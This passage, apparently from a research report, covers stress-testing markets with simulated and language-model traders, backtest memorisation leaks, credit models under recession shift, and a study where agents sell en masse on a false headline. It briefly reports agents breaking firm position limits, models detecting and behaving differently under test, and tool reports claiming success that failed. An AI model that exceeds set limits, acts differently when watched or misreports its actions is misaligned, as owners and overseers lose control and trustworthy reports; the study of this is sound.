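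When prices swing widely, a market maker that buys a share may lose more before reselling it than it could earn from the difference between its buying and selling prices. It can respond by quoting worse prices, offering to buy fewer shares, or leaving the market. The next sale then moves the price further, which raises volatility again.

Wang and Saxena build this into their rule by letting λ increase with the volatility of the past 60 seconds, up to five times its usual value, because liquidity thinned in this way in 2010. At the highest λ, excess sales of 1,000 shares in one second lower the price by $2 instead of 40 cents. A tester who uses the square-root law can raise σ during the crash, but should be careful with V, because trading volume often jumps in a crash and a larger V makes the predicted impact smaller even if hardly any patient buyers are left.

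### Why a realistic simulator can still get a crash wrong

Developers validate a simulator by comparing its output with known features of real markets. Simulated returns should have fat tails, meaning more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts. Volatility should cluster, and large orders should move the price by realistic amounts.

Comparisons of simulated and real prices can be weaker checks than they look. Byrd and colleagues compared the two on two days and found them similar. But the background traders in their simulation receive the real price, with some noise, as news. This makes the simulated price follow the real one, so the similarity is partly built in. The news also pulls the simulated price back towards the recorded path after any shock, which is a serious drawback if the tester wants to know whether a fall would cause further falls.

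A model can also pass one test for the wrong reason. Bouchaud and colleagues discuss a family of models in which price impact correctly grows with the square root of order size. But these models also predict that executing an order ten times as fast will move the price about three times as far, whereas in real data speed makes almost no difference.

Wang and Saxena's price rule has a similar weakness. If the seller of 220,000 shares took 50 minutes instead of five, the gap needed to attract enough value traders would shrink from $9.17 to about 92 cents. This may not matter for studying a sudden crash, but the rule would be a poor guide to how slowly a fund should sell in an ordinary market.

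The largest problem is that ordinary days reveal little about the assumptions that matter most in a crash. Suppose the value traders bought 40 shares per second, instead of 80, for each dollar the price was below the fundamental value. On a calm day, the price would typically stay within about 6 cents of the fundamental value instead of 4, a difference that is easy to miss. In the crash, it would fall by about $18 instead of $9.

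Past crashes offer limited help with these choices because each involved a different mix of traders. Vidler and Walsh (2025) note in *Shifting Power* that researchers have no agreed method for fitting agent-based models to data.

### Language models as simulated traders

Hand-written rules limit what simulated traders can do, whereas traders run by a language model can respond to situations the designer did not foresee. They may also behave like people, because the model learned from human writing. Three studies from 2025 tested how such traders behave, and two compared them directly with people.

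Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, put GPT-4o traders, usually eight at a time, into a market with an order book. Each trader had a short instruction to act as, for example, a value investor or a market maker. The models are too slow for continuous trading, so the market runs in rounds and processes their orders in random sequence. Each share pays an expected dividend of $1.40 per round, and cash earns 5% interest, so a share is worth $1.40 / 0.05 = $28.

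The traders stuck to their instructions even when doing so lost them money. The price rose towards $28 when it started at $14, but was still far too high after 15 rounds when it started at $56. Lopez-Lira concludes that the models were better at correcting low prices than high ones. But two of the eight traders were told to be optimistic and none were told to be pessimistic, which may explain part of the result.

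*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a classic experiment in which human traders often produce bubbles. Participants trade a share for 30 periods, knowing that it is worth 14 units throughout. The paper compared markets of 20 copies of a single model with 19 human markets. The table shows the square root of the paper's mean squared errors, which is roughly the typical distance between the price and 14.

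| Traders | Typical distance from 14 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| People | 20.7 |

Even the worst model kept prices much closer to 14 than people did. Copies of one model also used less varied strategies than a group of people. Henning and colleagues then mixed all six models in three further markets. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, and the third produced a bubble with a lower peak than in typical human markets. The researchers advise against using language models as substitutes for human participants.

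del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, tested forecasting instead of trading. Six participants predict a price for 50 periods, and their average forecast determines the actual price. In one version, optimism raises the price, as it does in a stock market:

price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3) + noise.

In the other, optimism lowers the price, as when farmers expect high prices and plant too much:

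price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + noise.

If everyone forecasts 60, the price settles at 60 in both versions. If the average forecast is 70, the price is about 69.5 in the first version and 50.5 in the second, so errors last much longer in the first.

Like people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 followed trends in the first version but not in the second. In the second version, people settled near 60 within about 10 periods, GPT-4 took 10 to 15, and GPT-3.5 took about 25. The models' forecasting strategies again varied less than people's. GPT-4 settled when its memory included its reasoning from the last three periods, but not when it included only the last one.

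In one simulated market with GPT-3.5 agents, a bubble ended when one agent lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though the same agent wrote that the price would rise further. The turning point probably came from randomness in the model's output rather than a change in outlook, which is a concern for anyone who uses these models to study crashes.

Prompt wording can also have strange effects. Vidler and Walsh had GPT-4o mini decide whether simulated clients wanted to trade government bonds, and even a slight suggestion of reluctance in the prompt stopped all trading. A tester could mistake this effect of the prompt for evidence about how liquidity disappears.

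### What newer models have changed

The early results suggested that language models trade more calmly than people. Newer studies show that this depends on the model and on who else is in the market.

*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in a related forecasting experiment. The share is again worth 60, and optimistic forecasts again raise the price. The study counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. The table compares some of the models with people.

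| Traders | Markets with a bubble | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to lose half the peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 | 100% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | | |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | | |

Qwen3-14B comes close to people in how often and how far it overprices the share, but its bubbles rise faster and collapse more slowly. The speed of the collapse matters most for a stress test. The human figures come from only six markets, so small differences mean little.

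The bubbles came mostly from models of intermediate capability. Weak models did not extrapolate trends strongly enough to produce bubbles, and some of the most capable models avoided them by calculating that the share was worth 60. When Saxena and colleagues switched off Qwen3-14B's reasoning, its bubbles disappeared.

They also ran 50 markets with six different models each. Only two of the six models produced bubbles when every trader in the market was the same model, yet about half of the mixed markets had one. In another test, they put Gemini-3-Flash in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini first forecast a price of 60, then began predicting what the others would forecast. It earned more than the Qwen copies, and the bubbles became sharper. GPT-5 Mini also stopped forecasting 60 but forecast more cautiously, which slowed the rise in prices.

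Several newer models, including o3 and Gemini-3-Flash, identified the experiment from its instructions. Saxena and colleagues think this does not explain their main results, because none of the models could recall how high the original bubbles went. Still, a model that behaves sensibly in a famous experiment might not do so in an unfamiliar crisis.

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested 14 models in a market much like that of Henning and colleagues. The results also varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B had a mean squared error of 114 and the later Llama 3.3 70B had one of 0.05, so a result for one version of a model can be useless for judging the next.

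On average, the language models forecast that recent price rises would continue, as many people do. But they acted on their forecasts much more consistently than human investors, who often leave their holdings unchanged after changing their minds. This could make a market of language models react faster to a change in expectations.

Ouyang and Sui also report that the models tended to sell shares that had gained value and keep those that had lost it, a well-known human bias. This finding is less convincing because they treat each trader's starting shares as bought for 14, their true value. Selling at a gain therefore often means selling an overpriced share, as a rational trader would. They control for each trader's price forecasts, but this may not remove the problem entirely.

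Their other experiment has a clearer result. Prompts that discouraged particular biases made bubbles smaller, and prompts that encouraged them made bubbles larger.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) replaced random traders with copies of one of three language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the information the models shared was accurate, the price stayed closer to fundamental value as they made up more of the market.

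### Which questions these simulations can answer

Simulated markets are good for comparisons. A tester can run the same crash with and without a loss limit, using the same random numbers, and see how much the limit helps. The tester should then repeat the comparison with fewer value traders, thinner liquidity and a different impact law. If the limit helps every time, the conclusion doesn't depend on knowing which version is right.

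Simulated markets are much less reliable for predicting how deep a real crash will be, as the example with 40 and 80 shares shows. They can't give the probability of a crash, because the tester decides when the shock arrives.

Language-model traders are most useful for studying how language-model traders behave. A firm can test the exact model and instructions it plans to use, including in a market with other models, and should test again after every update. The evidence for using them in place of people is poor, especially for simulating a panic, when differences between models and people in speed and variety of behavior could change the outcome.

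Simulations can also estimate how many copies of a system the market can absorb, but the estimate should be a range. Suppose each copy sells 0.01% of daily volume, and a 1% fall in price would trigger another round of selling. With volatility σ = 2%, the square-root law implies that 2,500 copies selling together would cause that fall. Under a linear rule that predicts the same price impact for an order of 4% of daily volume, 1,000 copies would be enough. If volatility doubles and volume stays the same, the square-root estimate drops to 625.

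## Testing a single trading or lending model

A tester needs to know what one copy of a system does under stress before working out how many copies a market can absorb. Scenarios and simulated markets supply the conditions, but the tester still has to decide what to hold fixed, how often to repeat the test, what to compare the system with, and what to measure.

### A test protocol

The tester first freezes the system by recording the exact model version, instructions, settings, tools and data sources, and changing none of them until the test is over. For language-model agents, the parts around the model can matter as much as the model. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe two trading services that their company ran. On one, agents saw a list of the three assets that had risen most. An asset just inside the list was about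 1.75 times as likely to be picked as one just outside it, so a longer list would have changed the agents' trades. *When Agents Trade* (2025) also found, in a live test, that results varied less with the choice of model than with the design of the agent around it.

The scenarios should include more than one kind of bad market. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) used three periods in US shares: the crash and rebound of 2020, the slow decline of 2022, and the rally from January to November 2026. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 lost a third of its value in 23 trading days in 2020 but ended that year up 17%. In 2022 it lost 19%. An agent that simply holds shares therefore makes money in two of the three periods, and testers can see how much it could lose along the way only by tracking its value during 2020.

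Each scenario then needs many runs, because language models choose their words partly at random. In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model on the same days ended 5.2 percentage points of return apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. If returns vary between runs roughly as a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the average gap between two runs is 2s/√π ≈ 1.13s, so s is about 4.6 points. The difference between two models' averages over n runs each then has a standard error of

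4.6 × √(2/n).

To detect a true difference of 3 points, this should be at most about 1.5 points, which takes 19 runs of each model.

Running a model more times on the same days doesn't average out the chance market moves on those days. Barton and colleagues found that treating every position as independent made their uncertainty ranges about 2.5 times too narrow, because positions opened on the same day depend on the same market moves. Precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so their 6,400 positions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Changing an agent's schedule by about 15 minutes could turn an $88 loss into a $21 gain.

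The usual baseline is to buy equal amounts of every available share and hold them. A second comparison shows where the return came from. Wang fits each run's daily returns to

return above cash = α + β₁ × market + β₂ × size + β₃ × growth + β₄ × momentum + noise.

The βs measure how strongly the portfolio follows the whole market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners. α is the remaining return, which is attributed to skill at picking shares. None of the 91 runs, across six models, had a statistically significant α. The four exposures accounted for 78% of the return in the median run, and a simple trend-following rule made more money than any agent. A stress tester can also use βs estimated in a calm period to predict losses in a crash. If β₁ is 1.3 and the other exposures are small, the portfolio should lose about 39% when the market falls 30%.

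Finally, the tester logs every failure. In Wang's benchmark, an unreadable reply or a failed call to the model leaves the portfolio unchanged. That is harmless on most days, but in a market crash it has the same effect as deciding to keep every holding, so the tester should log it separately from a deliberate choice to hold. The tester also can't rely on the agent's own report of what it did. In one of Barton and colleagues' tests, 14.9% of tool calls failed even though the connection reported success. In one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without the protective orders they should have had.

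### What to measure

**Maximum drawdown** is the largest fall from a peak during the test. If Vₜ is the portfolio's value at time t and Mₜ is its highest value so far,

maximum drawdown = the largest value of (Mₜ − Vₜ) / Mₜ.

A portfolio that goes from 100 to 120, 90, 130 and then 110 has a maximum drawdown of (120 − 90)/120 = 25%, although it ends with a 10% gain. Longer tests give the portfolio more chances to fall, so drawdowns are comparable only between tests of the same length.

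**Expected shortfall** uses the losses from many runs. With N runs sorted from the largest loss L₁ downwards, the 5% expected shortfall is

(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₖ) / k, where k = 0.05N.

Suppose the ten worst losses in 200 runs are 42, 26, 21, 18, 16, 15, 14, 13, 13 and 12%. Their average is 19%, but without the 42% loss it is 16.4%. Because one run can change the average this much, 200 runs give only a rough estimate. The average also depends on the scenarios the tester chose, and it does not measure the chance of such a loss in real life.

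**Decision latency**, the delay between new information and the resulting order, can rise in a crisis because a language model has more news to process. The tester should therefore report the slowest decision times as well as the typical one. If the price is falling by 2% a minute, a 30-second delay in selling costs about 1%.

**Decision stability** can be measured with a flip rate:

flip rate = scenarios in which the decision changes / all scenarios tested.

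The tester first repeats identical inputs, then makes changes that should not matter, such as rewording a headline. If 35% of decisions change on identical inputs and 45% change after the rewording, only about 10 percentage points are due to the wording. Barton and colleagues ran 280 recorded situations three times each and did not let the models choose to do nothing. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen3.7 models did so in about 90% to 95%. These changes did not measurably hurt performance, because all the choices performed about as well as chance. They would matter far more if the models were choosing between holding a position and selling all of it.

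For a lending model, a small change in an input should also move the score in a sensible direction. For example, a borrower who misses more payments should not look safer. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, used credit card data to test a model without this constraint. Small increases in its inputs moved the score in the wrong direction in 9% to 15% of cases. This never happened in models built with the constraint, though they ranked borrowers somewhat less accurately. Lenders often accept the lower accuracy to satisfy model-risk rules.

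**Abstention** is the share of cases in which the model declines to act or refers the decision to a person. Doing nothing is safe when an agent holds cash but dangerous when it holds falling shares, so tests should count these cases separately. A lender also needs enough staff to review the cases its model refers. If a recession raises referrals from 2% to 20% of 10,000 daily applications, loan officers will have 2,000 files to read each day instead of 200.

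All of these measures are based on what the system does, which can differ from what it writes. Some of Barton and colleagues' agents traded with borrowed money, and the exchange would forcibly close their positions if they lost enough. Agents that wrote down how far they were from that point had forced closures more often than agents that didn't (5.8% against 1.2%). Barton and colleagues think agents mostly stated the distance when they were about to trade aggressively.

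### Why backtests flatter language models

A language model's training data may cover the period on which it is being tested. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4o recalled S&P 500 closing values to within 1% for dates covered by its training data, but made huge errors for later dates.

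This knowledge can inflate profits. *Profit Mirage* (2025) tested five published agent designs, all running on GPT-4o, in two periods when the market rose by similar amounts (13.8% and 13.4%). One period was in 2021 and the other in 2024, after the model's training data ended. All five did much worse in the later period. Other differences between the periods may have contributed, but a similar drop in all five fits the memory explanation well.

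Telling a model to ignore data it has memorized doesn't stop it from using that data. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models about past economic data, share prices and interest-rate decisions. On the questions that best test memory, GPT-5 was right 76% of the time, while chance was about 27%, but it claimed to know the answer to only 38% of the full set. Telling it to answer as if on a past date cut its claims of knowledge from 39% to 1% but barely changed its accuracy. Published training cutoffs were unreliable too. Llama 3.3 70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021.

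A stronger remedy is to mask the data by replacing company names with codes and dates with day numbers. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for Chinese shares in *From Knowing to Doing*. With the real stock code visible, one model recommended buying more of a "defensive blue-chip", although the only other data it had were numbers derived from prices and trading volumes. Given the same numbers with the code hidden, it declined to trade in all 25 trials. When ten models tried to identify the masked shares, their first guesses were right at most 3% of the time.

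Masking also removes facts that a real trader could legitimately use. It may work less well for famous crashes than for the periods from 2024 onwards on which Zhu and colleagues tested it. Few markets have ever fallen by a third in 23 trading days, so a model might identify March 2020 from the numbers alone. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

A live test avoids the memory problem because the model can't have learned about events that haven't happened yet. But it can't be repeated, and the tester has to wait for a crash. Invented crashes like those described earlier can be repeated and are new to the model, which makes them especially useful for testing language-model agents.

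The test itself can also give a model information from the future. Many backtests match news to prices by calendar date, so a headline from 4:05 p.m. is paired with that day's 4 p.m. closing price. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good company news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when news was matched by date, but lost 0.07% when each headline was available only after its publication time.

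Wang detects such leaks by replaying an agent's recorded replies in a copy of the market where everything after a chosen day is random. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, the test has leaked later information. This method caught all 48 leaks Wang planted, but only when the chosen days were days the agent made decisions.

### How AI traders performed in 2025 and 2026

*StockBench* (Chen, Yao et al., 2025) tested 13 language models on trading 20 large US shares from March 3 to June 30, 2025, a period that included a sharp fall and a recovery. Each result is the average of three runs. The table shows some of the models.

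| Trader | Return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (instruct version) | 2.4% | 11.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.9% | 11.8% |
| Buy and hold | 0.4% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.3% | 13.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −2.8% | 14.4% |

All 13 models had smaller drawdowns than buying and holding, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that the agents can manage risk. Cash holdings are a simpler explanation, because the agents started with only cash while the baseline was fully invested from the start. A portfolio with 15% in cash and the rest in the baseline's shares would have a drawdown of about 13%.

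The other test supports this doubt. From January to April 2025, when the market was falling, every agent did worse than buying and holding. Holding extra cash should help in a falling market, so the agents' choices of what and when to trade probably hurt them. From May to August, when the market rose, every agent beat the baseline. GPT-OSS-120B went from last place in the downturn to first in the recovery, so a ranking from one kind of market is weak evidence of how agents will rank in another. The tests also did not include trading costs.

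Longer tests have not found much skill either. Zhu and colleagues tested ten models on masked Chinese shares from January 2024 to April 2026. Most of the returns came from exposure to the market and to particular types of share. Picking individual shares had almost no effect on one model's returns and lowered those of the other nine.

*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on live prices with simulated money from April 13 to May 13, 2026. The models traded US shares and cryptocurrencies and could make decisions every four hours. In one version of the test, their instructions set firm limits, for example on borrowing and on how much they could hold in one asset.

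| Model | Return | Maximum drawdown | Decisions within the firm limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.8% | 4.3% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 5.2% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Max | 4.4% | 5.7% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 4.9% | 89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1% | 5.2% | 83% |

DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 earned almost the same return, but GPT-5.4 broke the limits far more often. The agents often had the right limit for a single asset but failed to add a new order correctly to their existing holdings. There was no crash that month, so these mistakes cost little. During a crash, the same mistake could leave an agent holding far more of a falling asset than its owner allowed.

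Agents can follow simpler rules reliably. Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to hold 30% cash when the market looked uncertain or risky. In six paired comparisons, the share of its portfolio in stocks fell every time, by 30 percentage points on average, and the average maximum drawdown was 9.4 points smaller. The rule reduced the amount at risk but did not make the model better at choosing stocks.

Barton and colleagues' services provide the largest record of agents in use. On the newer service, customers' agents traded cryptocurrency contracts with borrowed money from June to August 2026, mostly in simulated accounts. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how volatile the market had been. The median position was five times the money behind it in every group, although hourly volatility ranged from about 0.31% in the least volatile group to 1.75% in the most volatile.

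Over 24 hours, those figures correspond to typical price moves of about 1.5% and 8.6% (the hourly figure times √24). At five times leverage, a customer would typically gain or lose 7.5% of their stake in a day in a calm market and 43% in a volatile one. Forced closures rose from 0.7% of positions in the calmest group to 4.3% in the most volatile. They would be more common on the actual exchange, which closes losing positions earlier than the simulation did. Leverage depended heavily on a risk setting that customers chose in advance, so much of this danger was visible before the agents traded.

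There is less evidence on reinforcement-learning traders. In *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026), language models scored masked shares, and a trader trained by reinforcement learning used the scores to choose a portfolio. From January to August 1, 2025, the system had a Sharpe ratio (average return above cash divided by volatility, on a yearly scale) of 1.40, with a spread of 0.22 across 20 training runs. That spread doesn't account for luck in the period tested. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio measured over T years is roughly 1/√T, or about 1.3 for seven months, so a trader with no skill could easily have scored 1.40. Over 2024 and 2025 together, the system did better in volatile markets than in steadily rising ones, which is encouraging for stress testing, but neither year contained a crash on the scale of 2008.

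*LiveTradeBench* (2025) found in 50 days of live tests that success in one market did not carry over to another. None of these tests included planted false news, but Wang and Saxena found that a single fake headline made three language models sell their whole position.

### Conditions outside the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the conditions in which it is used. In the main study, Tan trained credit models on US mortgages issued in 2004 and 2005. The training data, which also covered the loans' early life, included only unemployment rates between 4.4% and 5.6%. Tan then tested the models on loans from 2007 to 2009, when unemployment reached 10%. The Fed's 2026 scenario contains almost the same jump in unemployment.

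A tester can detect unfamiliar inputs before any loan goes bad. The ellipsoid formula from the search for the worst plausible move works here too, with μ and Σ taken from the training data. A large value means that an applicant or a market differs greatly from that data. A change in how the inputs relate to outcomes is harder to detect. Two borrowers may have the same income and credit score, but the one who borrows just before a recession is more likely to lose their job, and the lender finds this out only when payments stop.

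A worked example shows what this does to a lender. Suppose a model gives a borrower a 2% chance of default, and a recession triples the odds of default. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they rise from 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204 to 0.0612. The new probability is

0.0612 / (1 + 0.0612) ≈ 5.8%.

If the lender loses 45% of the loan in each default, the expected loss rises from 0.9% of the loan (0.02 × 45%) to about 2.6% (0.058 × 45%). On £1 billion of such loans, that is £26 million instead of £9 million. If the lender charges 3% above its funding costs, its margin after expected losses shrinks from 2.1% to 0.4%. If falling house prices also raise the loss per default to 60%, the expected loss is about 3.5% and the loans lose money.

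AUC, the most common measure of a credit model's accuracy, may not reveal a large rise in defaults. It is the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who defaults had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Tripling every borrower's odds of default leaves their ranking unchanged, so the AUC can stay the same while losses nearly triple. A stress test therefore also has to compare the predicted and actual numbers of defaults.

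Tan's results look much like this example. Of the mortgages issued in 2004, 1.3% fell at least 90 days behind during the study's two-year window, compared with 9.8% of those issued in 2007. Yet the baseline model's AUC fell only from 0.885 on a random sample of loans to 0.857 on the crisis loans. The model still ranked borrowers well, but a lender that expected the 2004 default rate would have prepared for 13 defaults per 1,000 loans and faced 98.

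Adding economic data can make a lending model perform slightly worse on crisis loans. When Tan added unemployment and house prices to the model, its AUC rose by 0.017 on the random sample but fell by 0.002 on the crisis loans. The model was made of decision trees, which split data at thresholds learned from the training data. A split at 5% unemployment puts 5.6% and 10% in the same group.

Tan had more success using the same two series to adjust how the model weighed each borrower's payment history. This raised AUC on the crisis loans by 0.015 to 0.021. A lender approving 80% of applicants would have avoided 9 to 21 defaults per 10,000 approved loans. The gain was smaller on a separate set of mortgages from the same crisis, at 0.006 to 0.013. It also depended on averaging five versions of the final model. Single versions ranged from a loss of 0.011 to a gain of 0.018, so someone who trained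 only one could have concluded either that the adjustment helped or that it hurt.

Pandemic data are a poor substitute for a recession test. US unemployment reached 14.8% in 2020, but only 0.7% of that year's mortgages in Tan's sample counted as defaults, slightly fewer than before the pandemic. Emergency legislation let many borrowers pause their payments, which changed how lenders recorded missed payments. A model trained on these loans could learn that mass unemployment barely affects defaults.

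Other studies give more reason for optimism about machine learning in a crisis. Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Disentangling Liquidity-Constrained from Strategic Default*, trained a neural network on US commercial mortgages from before 2008 and tested it through the financial crisis, then did the same for Covid. A property's income remained a better predictor of missed payments than the size of the loan relative to the property's value. This suggests that the main causes of default were stable, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's predicted probabilities of default were accurate.

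*Predicting Credit Spreads and Ratings with Machine Learning* (2025) found that, during the pandemic in China, models trained on a rolling window of the latest six months performed well at predicting the extra interest companies pay on their debt. This approach works for market prices because they quickly show when a prediction was wrong. A mortgage lender can retrain just as often, but its newest loans have not yet had time to default.

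### When many lenders tighten together

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 5%. If a recession triples the odds of default, a borrower whose chance was 1.7% in normal times reaches that limit. An accurate model that accounts for the recession will refuse everyone whose chance in normal times was between 1.7% and 5%, all of whom it would have approved a year earlier. This protects the lender, but if most lenders do the same, businesses can't refinance their debts and fewer people can buy homes. Spending and house prices fall further, more borrowers default, and the models refuse even more applicants.

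A simple calculation shows why the number of lenders matters. Suppose the recession by itself raises the default rate by 3.8 percentage points, from 2% to 5.8%. Suppose also that when all lenders respond to a rise of one point, the resulting shortage of credit adds another 0.3 points. The total rise is then

3.8 × (1 + 0.3 + 0.3² + …) = 3.8 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 5.4 points,

which takes the default rate to 7.4%. If only one lender with 5% of the market responds, the added effect is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 points, and the total rise is less than 3.9 points. The 0.3 is made up, and the real figure would depend on how easily borrowers could find credit elsewhere.

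Lenders tightened credit in recessions long before they used machine learning, but shared models could make their responses more alike. The Bank of England warns that a common weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit, and could leave some households or businesses without services. If the shared error is to underestimate risk, lenders will lend too much in good times and then all correct the mistake at the same time.

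A test of one lender's model normally treats the recession as given, so it can't reveal this feedback. It can still record how many applicants the model would refuse in the scenario. A supervisor that collects this number from every lender can add up the lost credit and check whether the scenario was severe enough.

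## A complete test: language-model traders, a false headline and a falling price

Testing one agent can't show what happens when hundreds react to the same news. Wang and Saxena tested this with language-model agents, a false headline and two waves of selling. They first looked for safeguards in published designs and measured how three models make decisions. Then they put agents that decide as those models did into the simulated market described earlier, and switched on the safeguards those designs lacked, one at a time.

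### Safeguards that published designs lack

Wang and Saxena screened 127 papers and kept 15 that describe a trading agent in enough detail to assess. Fourteen of these agents read news, and 12 ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models when their papers came out. Two reviewers independently rated each paper against a checklist and agreed on 126 of 135 ratings.

No paper describes a way to halt trading without first calling the language model. That is a serious gap because the models are slow. TradingAgents, the most widely used design, took more than 240 seconds per decision in its fastest configuration, so it would complete only one during a five-minute crash. No paper requires the agent to confirm news with a second source before trading on it.

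The researchers also audited the code of the seven designs with an official release, because a program can contain safeguards that its paper doesn't mention. None of the seven enforces a loss limit or position limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the model writes a stop-loss (the price at which to sell to limit a loss) into its report, but no code acts on it. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code has neither. A language model did most of the auditing, and another confirmed the main findings against the source code.

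None of the seven releases can send an order to a broker, so a missing limit does no harm until someone connects a release to a brokerage account. Even then, the broker may enforce its own limits.

### How three models decided

The test used GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received 108 market snapshots and responded to each one three times, giving a single order to buy, sell or hold each time. A snapshot gave the share's recent prices and the agent's position of 300 shares, which it had either just bought or held at a 3% loss. Half of the snapshots also contained an unsourced report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, was investigating the company's accounts.

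Luna sold in 77% of the cases with this headline, and the other two models sold in 100%. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. The subject of the bad news made little difference. When the headline was about a lowered profit forecast or a chief executive's resignation, DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20.

Selling is a reasonable reaction for a single investor, because the report might have been true and the models could only reply with an order, not look for a second source. Wang and Saxena didn't test people on the same snapshots, so the models may be no more gullible than human traders. The danger comes from many agents selling everything in response to the same headline.

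Without a headline, the models differed more. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold after large falls if its position was already losing money, including in eight of nine answers after a 6% drop. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if it was losing money. Nine answers per situation is a small sample, so these results are rough.

The researchers then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. In one, from August 2000, a fake press release claimed that the SEC was investigating the technology company Emulex, that its chief executive had resigned, and that it was lowering its reported earnings. After several news organisations republished the release, the share price fell from $103.94 to $43 in 16 minutes, according to the SEC. Nasdaq halted trading, and the price closed at $105.75 after the hoax was exposed. The SEC (2000) put investors' trading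 losses in the millions of dollars.

| Hoax | Luna sold | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account, 2013 | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna nearly always held its shares after the Associated Press and Pentagon reports, usually explaining that the news needed confirmation. But it always sold after the Emulex press release, perhaps because the release looked like the company's own announcement.

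The table shows results for a version of the 2013 tweet in which the researchers replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President". With the original name, Gemini sold in 28% of cases. In 98 of the 116 replies where it didn't sell, it mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. Gemini had apparently recognised a famous event instead of judging whether the report was credible. A test that uses well-known hoaxes can therefore make a model look more capable than it is, as can a backtest on data it has memorised.

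### Checking the simulated market by hand

The simulated share is worth $100 throughout. The earlier calculation for this market, in which value traders buy 80 shares per second for each dollar of underpricing, works for any steady sale:

fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80.

Wang and Saxena do not give this formula. It follows from their settings, and their results without any agents match it closely.

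| Sale | Value traders | Fall from the formula | Fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 shares over ten minutes | as designed | $2.50 | 2.6% |
| 220,000 shares over five minutes | as designed | $9.17 | 9.2% |
| 120,000 shares over ten minutes | half as many | $5.00 | 5.1% |
| 220,000 shares over five minutes | half as many | $18.33 | 18.4% |
| 120,000 shares over ten minutes | twice as many | $1.25 | 1.3% |
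| 220,000 shares over five minutes | twice as many | $4.58 | 4.6% |

Most of the small differences come from random noise, which makes the price dip about 0.1% at some point in the hour even when nobody sells. The formula does not include the price impact λ, and halving or doubling λ hardly changes the simulated falls.

The test then adds 400 agents, each managing 300 shares for one private investor. Together they hold 120,000 shares, the same number as in the smaller sale. Each agent decides once every 240 seconds, the latency measured for TradingAgents, and the agents start at different times. Of the 15 published designs, 14 read news, so the false headline reaches the same proportion of the agents, about 373.

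If all 373 sell within one 240-second cycle, they sell an average of

373 × 300 / 240 ≈ 467 shares per second,

and the formula gives a fall of about $5.83. That is already more than twice the fall from the ten-minute sale, because the agents sell much faster.

The simulated fall was even larger, about 9.6%. The formula assumes steady selling, but each agent sells its 300 shares in one order, and several orders can arrive within a few seconds. These bursts raise volatility, which raises λ. The first order lowers the price by 12 cents, but an order of the same size lowers it by 60 cents when λ is at its highest. Ten such orders in quick succession can lower the price by several dollars before the value traders catch up.

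Two variations support this explanation. With 200 agents, the headline caused a crash in about nine runs out of ten. It caused no crashes when λ did not rise with volatility, or when each agent split its sale into four orders spread over the cycle.

### How many agents it takes

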